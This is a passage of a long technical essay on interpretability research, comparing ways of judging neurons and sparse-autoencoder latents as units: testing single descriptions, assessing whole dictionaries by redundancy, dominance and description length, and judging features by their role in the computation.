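$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that enters the MLP block, $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When the first factor is positive, $a_i$ has the same sign as the second. The neuron then adds $a_i$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its two poles push the residual stream in opposite directions. A neuron may have a different role at each pole, so 90% of poles is a more lenient count than 90% of neurons.

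The rise from 1.7% to 90% is a poor measure of progress in any case, since the models, the tools and the standards all changed, as DeepTech深科技 points out in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026). The clearest evidence about models comes from vision. When researchers first studied the image classifier Inception v1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret in a version with later improvements to the architecture but the same model size and training data. The improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, not to make neurons readable.

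In 2023, GPT-4 wrote its explanations from a fixed set of examples. Goodfire instead uses agents, which are language models that run their own experiments. The agents study a neuron's activations, propose a function for it, check its connections to other neurons and look for counterexamples.

Better tools also changed the interpretation of the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers used to study such neurons by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that this could mislead them because the training data contained so many cats and dogs that the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team kept the procedure closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also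 looked at what suppresses it most. They concluded that it detects a sharp V shape. Fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

Researchers need to test a description of a neuron by its predictions, because a clever person might be able to find something in common between any two objects after the fact. "Cats or cars" and "V shapes" lead to different predictions for a flame and for a round-faced cat, and in both cases the neuron's behaviour fits "V shapes" better. Researchers can therefore choose between these two descriptions with a few pictures, regardless of what the other neurons in the layer do.

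It matters whether the neuron is typical, because superposition would undermine single-neuron verdicts in a more basic way. If a network puts unrelated concepts together simply because they don't interfere, many other combinations would have worked almost as well. Cammarata accepts that what a neuron groups together would then reveal almost nothing. To see what happens when space runs out, he cut one layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to DeepTech深科技, the remaining neurons detected broader shapes, such as continuous curves and closed loops, instead of curves at particular angles, and did not become random mixtures.

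This counts against superposition in that layer, but curves at different angles are easy to merge into a general curve detector. A layer that had to represent both citations and Korean text would have no similarly obvious way to merge them. Cammarata explains apparent mixtures in language models by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things too. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

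### Testing descriptions on one language model

Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and identified three ways neurons could have turned out to be bad units. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, their strong firings might be too varied for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

They first tested weak activations, which descriptions usually fit worst. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons exert most of their downstream influence when they fire above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is a principled reason to give strong firings the most weight under the local view, since the model depends on them most. But the 2.9% is an average over text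 and can hide serious damage on a few unusual inputs.

Agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested whether models could use them. In the detection test, a judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions clearly carry a lot of information, but the figure is less impressive than it sounds because the neurons rarely fire. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 100, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest, the neuron will fire strongly in only about 16% of the passages the judge accepts.

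Unlike ordinary correlation, the simulation test accounts for how much a neuron's activation on each token affects the model's predictions. The researchers remove a neuron, which damages the predictions, and then substitute activations that a judge has predicted token by token from the description. A good description should reduce the damage. For strong activations, the simulated values undid 73% of the repairable damage. A mistake lowers the score more on a token where the model relies on the neuron than on one where the neuron hardly matters. The score still depends on one neuron and one description, although computing it requires running the rest of the network.

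For the third test, a model wrote new text from the description. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything the researchers had seen in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is hard to explain unless the description captures something the neuron responds to, because the writing model can't succeed by recognising familiar examples.

DeepTech深科技 describes a related experiment on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Agents wrote texts that should activate each neuron, along with near misses that were similar in meaning but shouldn't. Among the descriptions that the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. This partly measures sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues found difficult for the bridge latent, because the texts come from the concept and not from the neuron's past activations. The descriptions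 still have limits, since about a quarter of the texts that should have worked did not.

Writing new text from a description can't reveal what the description leaves out, however. If a neuron fires on both cats and tax law but its description mentions only cats, the description would still pass, because stories about cats would activate the neuron and stories about dogs would not. To discover the tax law, researchers have to sample texts that activate the neuron and check whether the description covers them, as the detection test does. Neither test is enough alone, but both concern a single neuron.

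High scores also don't establish that neurons are better units than other directions. A random direction in the space of a layer's neurons also has a value on every token, so agents could describe and test it in the same way. If random directions did equally well, the scores would reflect the agents, or regularities in text, more than the neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the abstract that reports the 95% and the 73% gives no figures for those baselines. Comparing neurons with other directions still doesn't require a list of the model's concepts.

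### What counts as one job

The most serious objection to the 90% estimate is that it depends on what the rater counts as one thing. Cammarata concedes this, noting that a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and people around Trump, and that a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Whether these weak responses count as separate concepts depends on how weak an activation the rater considers, and on whether "the Titanic and things like it" is one concept. Among strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% did not look like an arbitrary mixture, though the samples were small.

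The judgment also depends on the rater's own concepts. In a discussion of the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, one commenter imagines a detector for entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system. Someone who has never heard of entropy sees the detector's output rise both when the system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and concludes that the detector must be polysemantic. It is just as easy to mistake several concepts for one, because a vague enough phrase can make almost any collection of things sound like a single concept.

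A supporter of the local view could drop the requirement that a feature do only one job. "Fires on cats and on tax law" is a testable claim about one function. The agents in *NeuronScope* (2026) take this approach, sorting a neuron's firings into clusters, such as contextual causation and prepositional usage, and describing each cluster separately. The drawback is that descriptions get longer. With enough clusters, a description could predict every firing without helping the reader understand the neuron.

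Tigges and colleagues instead group a neuron's firings by computational function and treat the similarity of the texts as a secondary question. For each firing, they trace which upstream neurons drove it and which downstream neurons used the result. They then cluster these small circuits into "modes". Two firings on very different texts belong to the same mode if they involve the same circuitry. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode.

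This is an improvement, because researchers can measure how much two circuits overlap, while people may never agree on whether steam engines belong with the Titanic. But someone still has to judge how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes, and how much influence makes one of them dominant.

It also makes it harder to judge a neuron by itself, since other neurons now help determine how many jobs it has. But a researcher can measure which neurons caused a firing without knowing what any of them represents, and a model's neurons, unlike its concepts, are easy to list. Naming a mode is harder, because to say what the Colorado neuron contributes in a given circuit, a researcher would naturally look at descriptions of the neurons around it, and some of those will be wrong or missing. Goodfire's method can therefore do without a full set of *concepts*, but it must take the other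 *components* into account, and in that respect it comes close to the role view.

Whether a neuron looks interpretable can depend greatly on whether people examine its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by those inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it might still contribute one concept in one context and a different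 one elsewhere.

Cammarata found a similar error with the Titanic neuron. Some of its apparently unrelated firings occurred just before the word "boat", which the neuron was helping to predict, and the tool had missed this because it only used earlier text. A description of one unit can cover both its inputs and its effects, so mistakes like these don't refute the local view. But a label based only on top-activating texts leaves out the unit's effects.

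### Unusual text and larger models

In a forum post of 14 November, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies on the question of evidence by asking which prompts and documents Goodfire used. Because people want interpretability partly to anticipate strange behaviour, testingthewaters argues, explanations should work in unfamiliar situations and tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), rare tokens that make models behave oddly, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

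The criticism is fair. Checking a neuron's description on ordinary text gives evidence only about ordinary text, and the neuron could do something quite different during a jailbreak. But researchers can address this while still studying only that neuron, by testing the same description on more unusual inputs. They can't test every input, so a verdict on one neuron should state the kinds of text it covers.

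Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire's result and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left the "shared expert", a sub-network that processes every token, untouched. When its neurons are included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts.

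These figures weaken the claim that neurons are sparse more than the claim that people can describe them. The fact that 286,000 neurons matter on each token of some other model doesn't make a description of the Colorado neuron less accurate. But anyone who hoped to explain a whole prediction one neuron at a time would have to read a very large number of descriptions.

The same study raises a subtler problem for neurons in mixture-of-experts models. Such a neuron runs only when a router sends a token to its expert. In two of the models, neurons looked unusually selective when measured on the tokens their router had sent, but they looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. A description of such a neuron may hold only for the tokens that reach it, and the router, not the neuron, excludes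 the rest. The study didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token comes in.

Other researchers doubted the larger conclusions of the October essay before the technical paper appeared. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure could be right even if most neurons have good descriptions, because people can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations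 of neurons matter is still an open question.

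## The case for judging the whole set

A dictionary in which every latent has a good description can still be a bad dictionary. It might have thirty latents for the letter P and none for the letter Q, or two latents that have different labels but the same function. Testing latents one at a time can show whether each responds to one concept, but not whether the dictionary avoids duplicates, covers everything and divides it at the right level of detail. Supporters of the set view therefore think researchers should judge the whole collection.

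Zhang and Wang argue for judging the whole set because people use features together. They start from attribution, which divides responsibility for a model's output among a set of units. The words of the prompt are poor units for this. If a model completes a syllogism about Socrates and attribution points to the token "Socrates", the model might have been responding to a person's name, the subject of a premise or just a capital letter. To tell these apart, people need a different unit for each concept, and they can't check for that by looking at one unit.

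### Five criteria for a set of features

In the ideal that Zhang and Wang describe, every concept has exactly one unit and every unit has exactly one concept. A set can fall short in four ways, each corresponding to a criterion: a concept can have no unit or several, and a unit can have no concept or several. They add sparsity because a dictionary could match units to concepts perfectly and still have a thousand units active on every input, and nobody could follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

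| Criterion | Condition | What a researcher has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Each unit has at most one concept | One unit |
| No dead units | Each unit has at least one concept | One unit |
| Non-redundancy | Each concept has at most one unit | Pairs of units |
| Completeness | Each concept has at least one unit | All the units and all the concepts |
| Per-input sparsity | Few units are active on any input | All the units active on an input |

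Only checking for completeness requires a full list of the model's concepts. A computer can check a dictionary of 16,384 latents for duplicates by comparing about 134 million pairs, without anyone knowing what else the network represents.

The table lists monosemanticity as a property of one unit, but counting a unit's concepts requires a list of concepts. The neuron that fires on dogs and cats has one concept if the list includes "pet" and two if it doesn't. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. This poses a difficulty for the local view but doesn't refute it, since a researcher can still test what the neuron fires on without any list.

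The number of units matters as well. If there are 1,000 concepts and 900 units, either some concepts have no unit or some units cover several. With 1,100 units, some are dead or duplicates. The SAE should therefore have as many units as there are concepts. Zhang and Wang have no list of concepts to check against, so they measure completeness by how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. Like explained variance, this measure can show that something is missing but not what.

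Even this rough measure shows a problem with choosing dictionaries by their features' scores. Zhang and Wang found that, across 246 SAEs, those that better preserved the model's predictions tended to have lower interpretability scores, with a correlation of −0.66. Among the smallest dictionaries, which had 4,096 latents, the correlation was −0.88. Differences in sparsity may well explain much of this, since an SAE with fewer active latents usually reconstructs less. Even so, a researcher who picked the small dictionary with the most interpretable latents would probably pick one that leaves a lot out.

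### Scoring the busiest latents separately

To score a dictionary, researchers usually average the scores of its latents and count every latent equally. Zhang and Wang object that a few latents account for much more of the activity than the rest. They define the dominance of latent $i$ on input $x$ as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{a_i(x)}{a_1(x)+a_2(x)+\dots+a_F(x)}$$

and average this share over many inputs. The ten latents that fire most often in a dictionary account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for over 30%. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the same ten would make up only 0.015% of an ordinary average. A misleading label on one of them would distort explanations of a great many inputs and hardly change the dictionary's score.

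Zhang and Wang therefore sort the latents by dominance, divide them into quarters and sample 20 from each. A language model describes each latent from 20 strongly activating texts and then answers 20 questions. For each question, it gets the description and three new texts, and ranks the texts by how strongly the latent fires on them. The latent fires strongly on one text, moderately on another, and weakly or not at all on the third. The latent's score is the share of questions where the model gets the whole order right, so random guessing would score about 17%. Dominance determines which latents the researchers sample and how they combine the results, but it isn't part of the score.

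Ranking texts by how strongly they activate a latent is more demanding than saying whether it fires. Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features and wrote two descriptions of each, a correct one and one that swapped strong and moderate activation. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while none of the yes-or-no tests they tried did so for more than 22.

They then ran the ranking test on more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, and the other three quarters averaged 64.1%. The dominant quarter did worse than the rest in 65.2% of the SAEs, compared with about half expected by chance.

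The gap is real in this collection of SAEs, but small. With 20 questions per latent, 2.3 percentage points is less than half a question. The gap also varies a lot. In BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents, the dominant quarter was 5.9 points behind. In two other designs, Gated and JumpReLU, it was slightly ahead. Zhang and Wang suspect that these two had too many active latents for dominance to mean much. The Gated SAEs typically had more latents active on an input than the activation vector has dimensions, so they were hardly sparse. But the dominant quarter was also 2.7 points ahead in the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained themselves on GPT-2. In larger models, they found that the dominant quarter was behind in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42–50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

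The size of the gap also depends on which models write and judge the descriptions. Changing them on six SAEs raised the average gap from 3.3 points to 18.8, but the dominant latents did worse every time. On two SAEs with ranking gaps of about 10 and 12 points, a yes-or-no test of the same latents showed no gap. This suggests that people can often describe when a dominant latent fires about as well as they can for any other latent, but not how strongly it fires.

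Some evidence doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on artificial activations built from 128 known concepts, and measured how much more closely each latent followed its best-matching concept than the next best. In 71 of these SAEs, the dominant quarter of latents did significantly worse on this measure. So bad descriptions don't fully explain the effect, though artificial concepts may be a poor guide to those in a language model. All of this is a good reason to report the busiest latents' scores separately, but I would not conclude that they are usually the worst.

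A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a latent has several meanings. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which could easily have been accidents of training. When the researchers removed these latents' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned very few frequent latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents, the new SAE still learned many frequent ones. The frequent latents therefore reflect something in the network.

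Some latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing the pair lowers that uncertainty. A reader could study the texts that activate these latents for a long time without guessing what they track. If many dominant latents are like this, they might score badly because the explainer looked for a topic when the latent was tracking a quantity. Zhang and Wang found that a gap of about two points remained when they compared dominant latents with others that fire about equally often, but they didn't match the latents by the kind of thing they represent.

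Other frequent latents fit the one-to-one ideal even less well. Sun and colleagues describe a pair that seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing the model towards one latent in such a pair often moved its continuation towards the idea that latent had marked *in that text*. A judge compared this pair's continuations with passages from the same text and couldn't tell which latent they matched in 4% of cases, but this rose to 71% when the passages came from other texts. The latents might work like a register that holds whichever topic is current. If so, they are useful to the network but have no fixed concept to be matched with. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents instead represent some general property that nobody has recognised.

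### Two latents for determiners

Redundancy is a clearer example of something that tests of single latents miss. In an SAE with 65,536 latents for the small language model Pythia-160M, latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Someone who examined either latent alone would probably give it a clear label and miss the redundancy.

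But the two have similar effects. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Zhang and Wang took 18 short prompts, such as "His ultimate", in which neither latent was active at the last token. They then added each direction at that token with equal strength. Both directions made the model more likely to continue with "aim". They raised the word's logit, the raw score behind its probability, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, about 0.47 more than two control latents did.

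Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. In their hypothetical example, an SAE has several latents that each respond to colour in a different kind of sentence, but none for colour in general. On any one input, a researcher would find only one of these shards active, label it partly by the kind of sentence, and might never learn that the model was using colour in the same way everywhere.

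It is less clear that the determiner latents are one concept. A cosine of 0.74 is an angle of about 42 degrees, so the directions are related but far from identical. The researchers also tested only one target word, which they had chosen during earlier exploration. Articles and possessives both signal that a noun is coming, so we should expect them to share some effects even if the network distinguishes them. A linguist might want one unit for determiners or two, depending on the question.

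Sharding also accounts for only a minority of close pairs. Among pairs of latents with a cosine of at least 0.7, about 22% fire in largely separate places, while about 30% fire in mostly the same places and are duplicates in a more ordinary sense. Dominant latents are more prone to redundancy overall. In the median SAE, a latent in the top quarter has 1.64 times as many close partners as the average active latent. Finding any of these pairs requires the rest of the dictionary but not a complete list of the network's concepts.

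### Choosing a dictionary by the length of its descriptions

The one-to-one ideal doesn't help a researcher decide how wide a dictionary should be, because the answer depends on the unknown number of concepts. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a criterion that doesn't require that number. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, it selects the one that allows the shortest description. This is the minimum description length principle, a version of Occam's razor.

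Imagine sending activation vectors to a friend who already has the decoder. For each input, you have to say which latents are active and how strongly. Picking out one of $F$ latents takes $\log_2 F$ bits, and giving its strength takes $B$ bits, where $B$ depends on how much precision you need. The description length, in bits per input, is therefore at most about

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 F)$$

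A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same accuracy, but identifying each one takes more bits. Someone who cared only about sparsity would keep widening the dictionary until every activation had its own entry and L0 was 1. The dictionary would then be a list of memorised examples, and nobody could learn from it what the examples have in common.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with GPT-2. They use 7 bits for each strength and compare a real SAE with two extremes, sending the 768 raw activations and giving every possible text of 128 tokens its own entry. The figures work out as follows:

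| Method | L0 | Entries to choose from | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none (all are sent) | 5,376 |
| One entry per text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which looks like a mistake. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so picking out one entry takes $128\times\log_2 50{,}257\approx 1{,}999$ bits. The formula then adds 7 bits for the strength, which gives 2,006, but Ayonrinde and colleagues seem to have multiplied by 7.

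The SAE still gives the shortest description, but the one from memorising is now only 1.4 times as long rather than ten times, and it is shorter than the raw activations. The comparison also favours the SAE, which reproduces only 93% of the variance while the other two methods lose nothing, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. On the other hand, the totals leave out the length of the decoder. An ordinary SAE's decoder is sent only once, so its length becomes negligible when spread over enough data, but the length of a list with $50{,}257^{128}$ entries never would. This is a much better reason to reject memorisation than the difference between 1,405 and 2,006.

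Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. Features in very wide, very sparse dictionaries looked like whole digits from the training set, while those in narrow dictionaries with many active features looked like small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest descriptions had features that looked like pen strokes. People would probably choose strokes too, because the same stroke can appear in several digits. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a dataset where people already know what sensible parts look like.

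### When splitting a feature saves bits

Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. This sometimes reveals a useful distinction, but it can also produce dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts, as Bricken and colleagues found. Sparsity is not enough to tell these cases apart, because splitting can improve sparsity even when there is nothing new to learn.

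Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with two concepts, A and B, each of which is either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B, and both fire when both concepts are present. A second dictionary has three latents that never fire together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the concepts and $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both are present, then

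$$L_0^{\text{two}}=p_A+p_B,\qquad L_0^{\text{three}}=p_A+p_B-p_{AB}$$

The split dictionary always has the lower L0 if the concepts ever occur together. To compare description lengths, we need the cost of saying whether a latent is on, which is the entropy of its firing probability:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The two-latent dictionary costs $H(p_A)+H(p_B)$ bits, and the split one costs $H(p_A-p_{AB})+H(p_B-p_{AB})+H(p_{AB})$. Suppose that A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. The result then depends on how often they occur together:

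| Both present on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If A and B were independent, they would overlap 1% of the time. At that rate, giving the combination its own latent lowers L0 but makes the description longer, so by this criterion the researcher should keep two latents. At 8%, the combination is common enough that a separate latent makes the description shorter. With these probabilities, the switch happens at an overlap of about 2.5%.

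Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use vocabulary to make a similar point. If you see a tree beside a sidewalk every day, you might save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree in a field, you would then need something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", so separate words for trees and sidewalks would have been better.

Experiments by Peng and colleagues also suggest that a tight limit on active latents causes much of the splitting usually attributed to width. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. As the dictionaries grew, the best latent for words beginning with "a" matched that concept less well, then improved again at the largest sizes. The largest SAEs also had more active latents per text. When the smaller SAEs were allowed just as many, the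 dip disappeared. This fits the example with A and B, in which pressure for a low L0 was the only reason to split unrelated concepts. A latent from a mid-sized dictionary could therefore look like a natural unit only because of a setting the researcher chose.

### Understanding one member at a time

Like Bricken and colleagues, Ayonrinde and colleagues think that people need parts they can understand one at a time. They therefore require what they call independent additivity. An explanation of several active latents together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each:

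$$e(\mathbf{z}_1+\mathbf{z}_2+\dots)\approx e(\mathbf{z}_1)+e(\mathbf{z}_2)+\dots$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the activity of latent $i$ alone and $e$ is its explanation. When explanations are in words, adding them mostly means listing them, as in "big", "blue" and "ball".

Even if people can understand each latent without the others, judging a latent still requires looking at the others, as the example with A and B shows. Both dictionaries tell you whether A, B, both or neither is present. If you could use what one latent reveals about the others, both dictionaries would need the same number of bits, 0.938 with a 1% overlap and 0.680 with 8%. The totals in the table differ only because they treat each latent separately. With a 1% overlap, this adds nothing for the dictionary with two latents and 0.016 bits for the one with three. With 8%, it adds 0.258 bits for two latents and about 0.005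 for three. In this example, then, choosing the shorter description means choosing the set whose latents are closest to independent.

So independent additivity justifies reading the members of a good set one at a time, using the tests that supporters of the local view recommend. But whether a set is good in this sense depends on how its members relate to one another. In both dictionaries, one latent has the direction for A. A researcher would correctly label it "A" in the two-latent dictionary and "A without B" in the split dictionary. Both labels would pass a test on new texts, so the results would not help the researcher choose between the dictionaries.

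Independent additivity is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because the decoder of an ordinary SAE always adds vectors correctly, but their meanings might not combine the same way. A latent for "fake" and a latent for "diamond" could each have an accurate label, but a fake diamond isn't a diamond, so adding the two labels gives the wrong meaning. The register-like latents that Sun and colleagues describe would violate the condition more seriously, because nobody could say what such a latent contributes without reading the rest of the text.

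Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves relax the condition for concepts that form a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so an SAE trained to be sparse may learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals. They suggest instead a latent for animals and one for birds that can fire only when the animal latent does. Describing which latents fire always takes fewer bits this way, though the saving can be small. If 10% of inputs involve animals and 3% involve birds, it takes 0.557 bits per input instead of 0.560. People would then understand each family of related features separately, rather than each feature. A researcher judging the bird latent would also have to look at the animal latent, but could still ignore the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

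### One activation, two explanations

Even after researchers have settled on a dictionary, it may explain the same activation in more than one way. Return to the directions for cats and cars, and suppose that the dictionary also contains the direction car−cat, with the label "a car and no cat". For a picture with both a cat and a car,

$$\text{cat}+\text{car}=2\,\text{cat}+(\text{car}-\text{cat})$$

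The left side reads "a cat and a car". The right side reads "very much a cat, and a car and no cat", which is close to a contradiction. Both use two latents and reproduce the activation exactly, so researchers who judge explanations only by accuracy and L0 cannot choose between them. Checking the three labels more carefully won't solve this choosing problem, because all three could accurately describe when their latents usually fire.

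In practice the encoder determines the answer, but it is only one way of finding strengths that reproduce the activation, and another encoder trained with the same decoder might give the other answer. Researchers could add a tie-breaker. The sparsity penalty in the SAE that Templeton and colleagues used depends on total activity, so it would be lower for the left side, at 2 against about 3.4 (if cat and car are perpendicular and have length 1). However, TopK SAEs don't have that penalty, and researchers would need to justify using it to decide which explanation is correct. Description length is another possible basis for the choice. Common strengths take fewer bits to send than rare ones, so if the cat latent usually fires at a strength of about 1 and seldom at 2, the left side probably has the shorter description. To apply this rule, a researcher has to know how often each of the competing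 latents fires and at what strengths.

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only dictionaries in which it can't arise. Suppose that at most $k$ latents are active at once. They require that for some fixed $\gamma>0$, and for every list of numbers $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries,

$$\|v_1\mathbf{d}_1+v_2\mathbf{d}_2+\dots+v_F\mathbf{d}_F\|_2\;\geq\;\gamma\,\|v\|_2$$

This is the lower restricted isometry property. If two explanations with at most $k$ latents each gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and would produce the zero vector. By the inequality, that difference must be zero, so the explanations are the same. The cat-and-car dictionary lacks this property because subtracting one side of its equation from the other leaves coefficients of −1 for cat, 1 for car and −1 for car−cat, and this combination equals zero.

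The condition solves the problem where it holds, but it must hold for every group of $2k$ latents in the dictionary. With 16,384 latents and $k=32$, there are roughly $10^{180}$ such groups, so nobody could check them one by one. Random directions in a large enough space are very likely to satisfy the condition, but trained dictionaries aren't random. Sun and colleagues found that frequent latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent can't have negative strength and the SAE needs two of them to cover both directions along a line. If both members of a pair fire equally, they almost cancel, so $\gamma$ would have to be very small. A sparsity limit will usually keep them from firing together, but it won't help with the cat and the car, where both explanations are equally sparse. The model's output on that picture won't help either, since later layers receive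 the same vector under both explanations.

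## The case for judging a feature by its role in the computation

People can use an accurate label to learn when a feature fires and a good dictionary to learn what else might fire instead, but they may still not know what the network does with these features. Supporters of the role view think this is the main gap, and that a longer list of features would not fill it.

### Why a longer list might not help

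The fullest argument for this position is Lewis Smith's, in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith separates three claims that researchers tend to run together:

- The weak linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents some or many of the concepts it uses as directions.
- The strong version holds that it represents all of them, or the vast majority, as directions.
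- The monosemanticity assumption is that each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand in isolation.

If the strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption are both true, a large enough catalogue of labelled features completely describes the model. Smith accepts only the weak hypothesis, because finding many readable directions does little to establish the other two claims. A network could compute entirely with directions and still have many that make no sense when examined individually.

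Smith's example is a loop counter, a variable that tracks how many times a loop has run in an ordinary program. Its job is simple and exact, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Suppose a network repeats some internal step several times while processing one token, and stores the count along one direction. The texts that activate this direction most strongly would be those that needed many repetitions, and they could be about anything. The direction would probably do badly on an intruder test, and an explainer model would find no topic to describe. But someone who had found the loop could label the direction "loop counter". Smith doesn't report finding such a counter, but sees no reason why a transformer shouldn't contain one.

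Smith found a real example while studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, where a verb may have to agree with a noun several words back ("the keys that the guard carries *are*"). Several SAE latents seemed to encode whether the noun was singular or plural. But their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something narrower, so a label based on those examples would have missed what the latents were doing in this circuit. Smith concludes, adapting Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may differ from place to place. This is one researcher's informal observation, reported without figures, but it is a problem for anyone who gives the strongest activations the most weight.

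Even a correct label can leave the computation unexplained. Saying that a model recognises Arabic "with its Arabic feature" explains little. The feature might only detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, which would be much harder to explain. In a later review of the post, Smith argues that this leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, then something must understand the feature, and at some point the explanation has to describe what the network does. Smith now thinks the post's title should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong.

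Some of what a network does may involve no feature at all. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge that no part of it represents. The chess program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep rated it higher. There may be no single internal state that contains this reason, in which case even a complete catalogue of states would omit it. This is the most ambitious part of the argument. It limits what features can explain, but it doesn't show that the labels people have given to features are false.

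### Nine latents for six units

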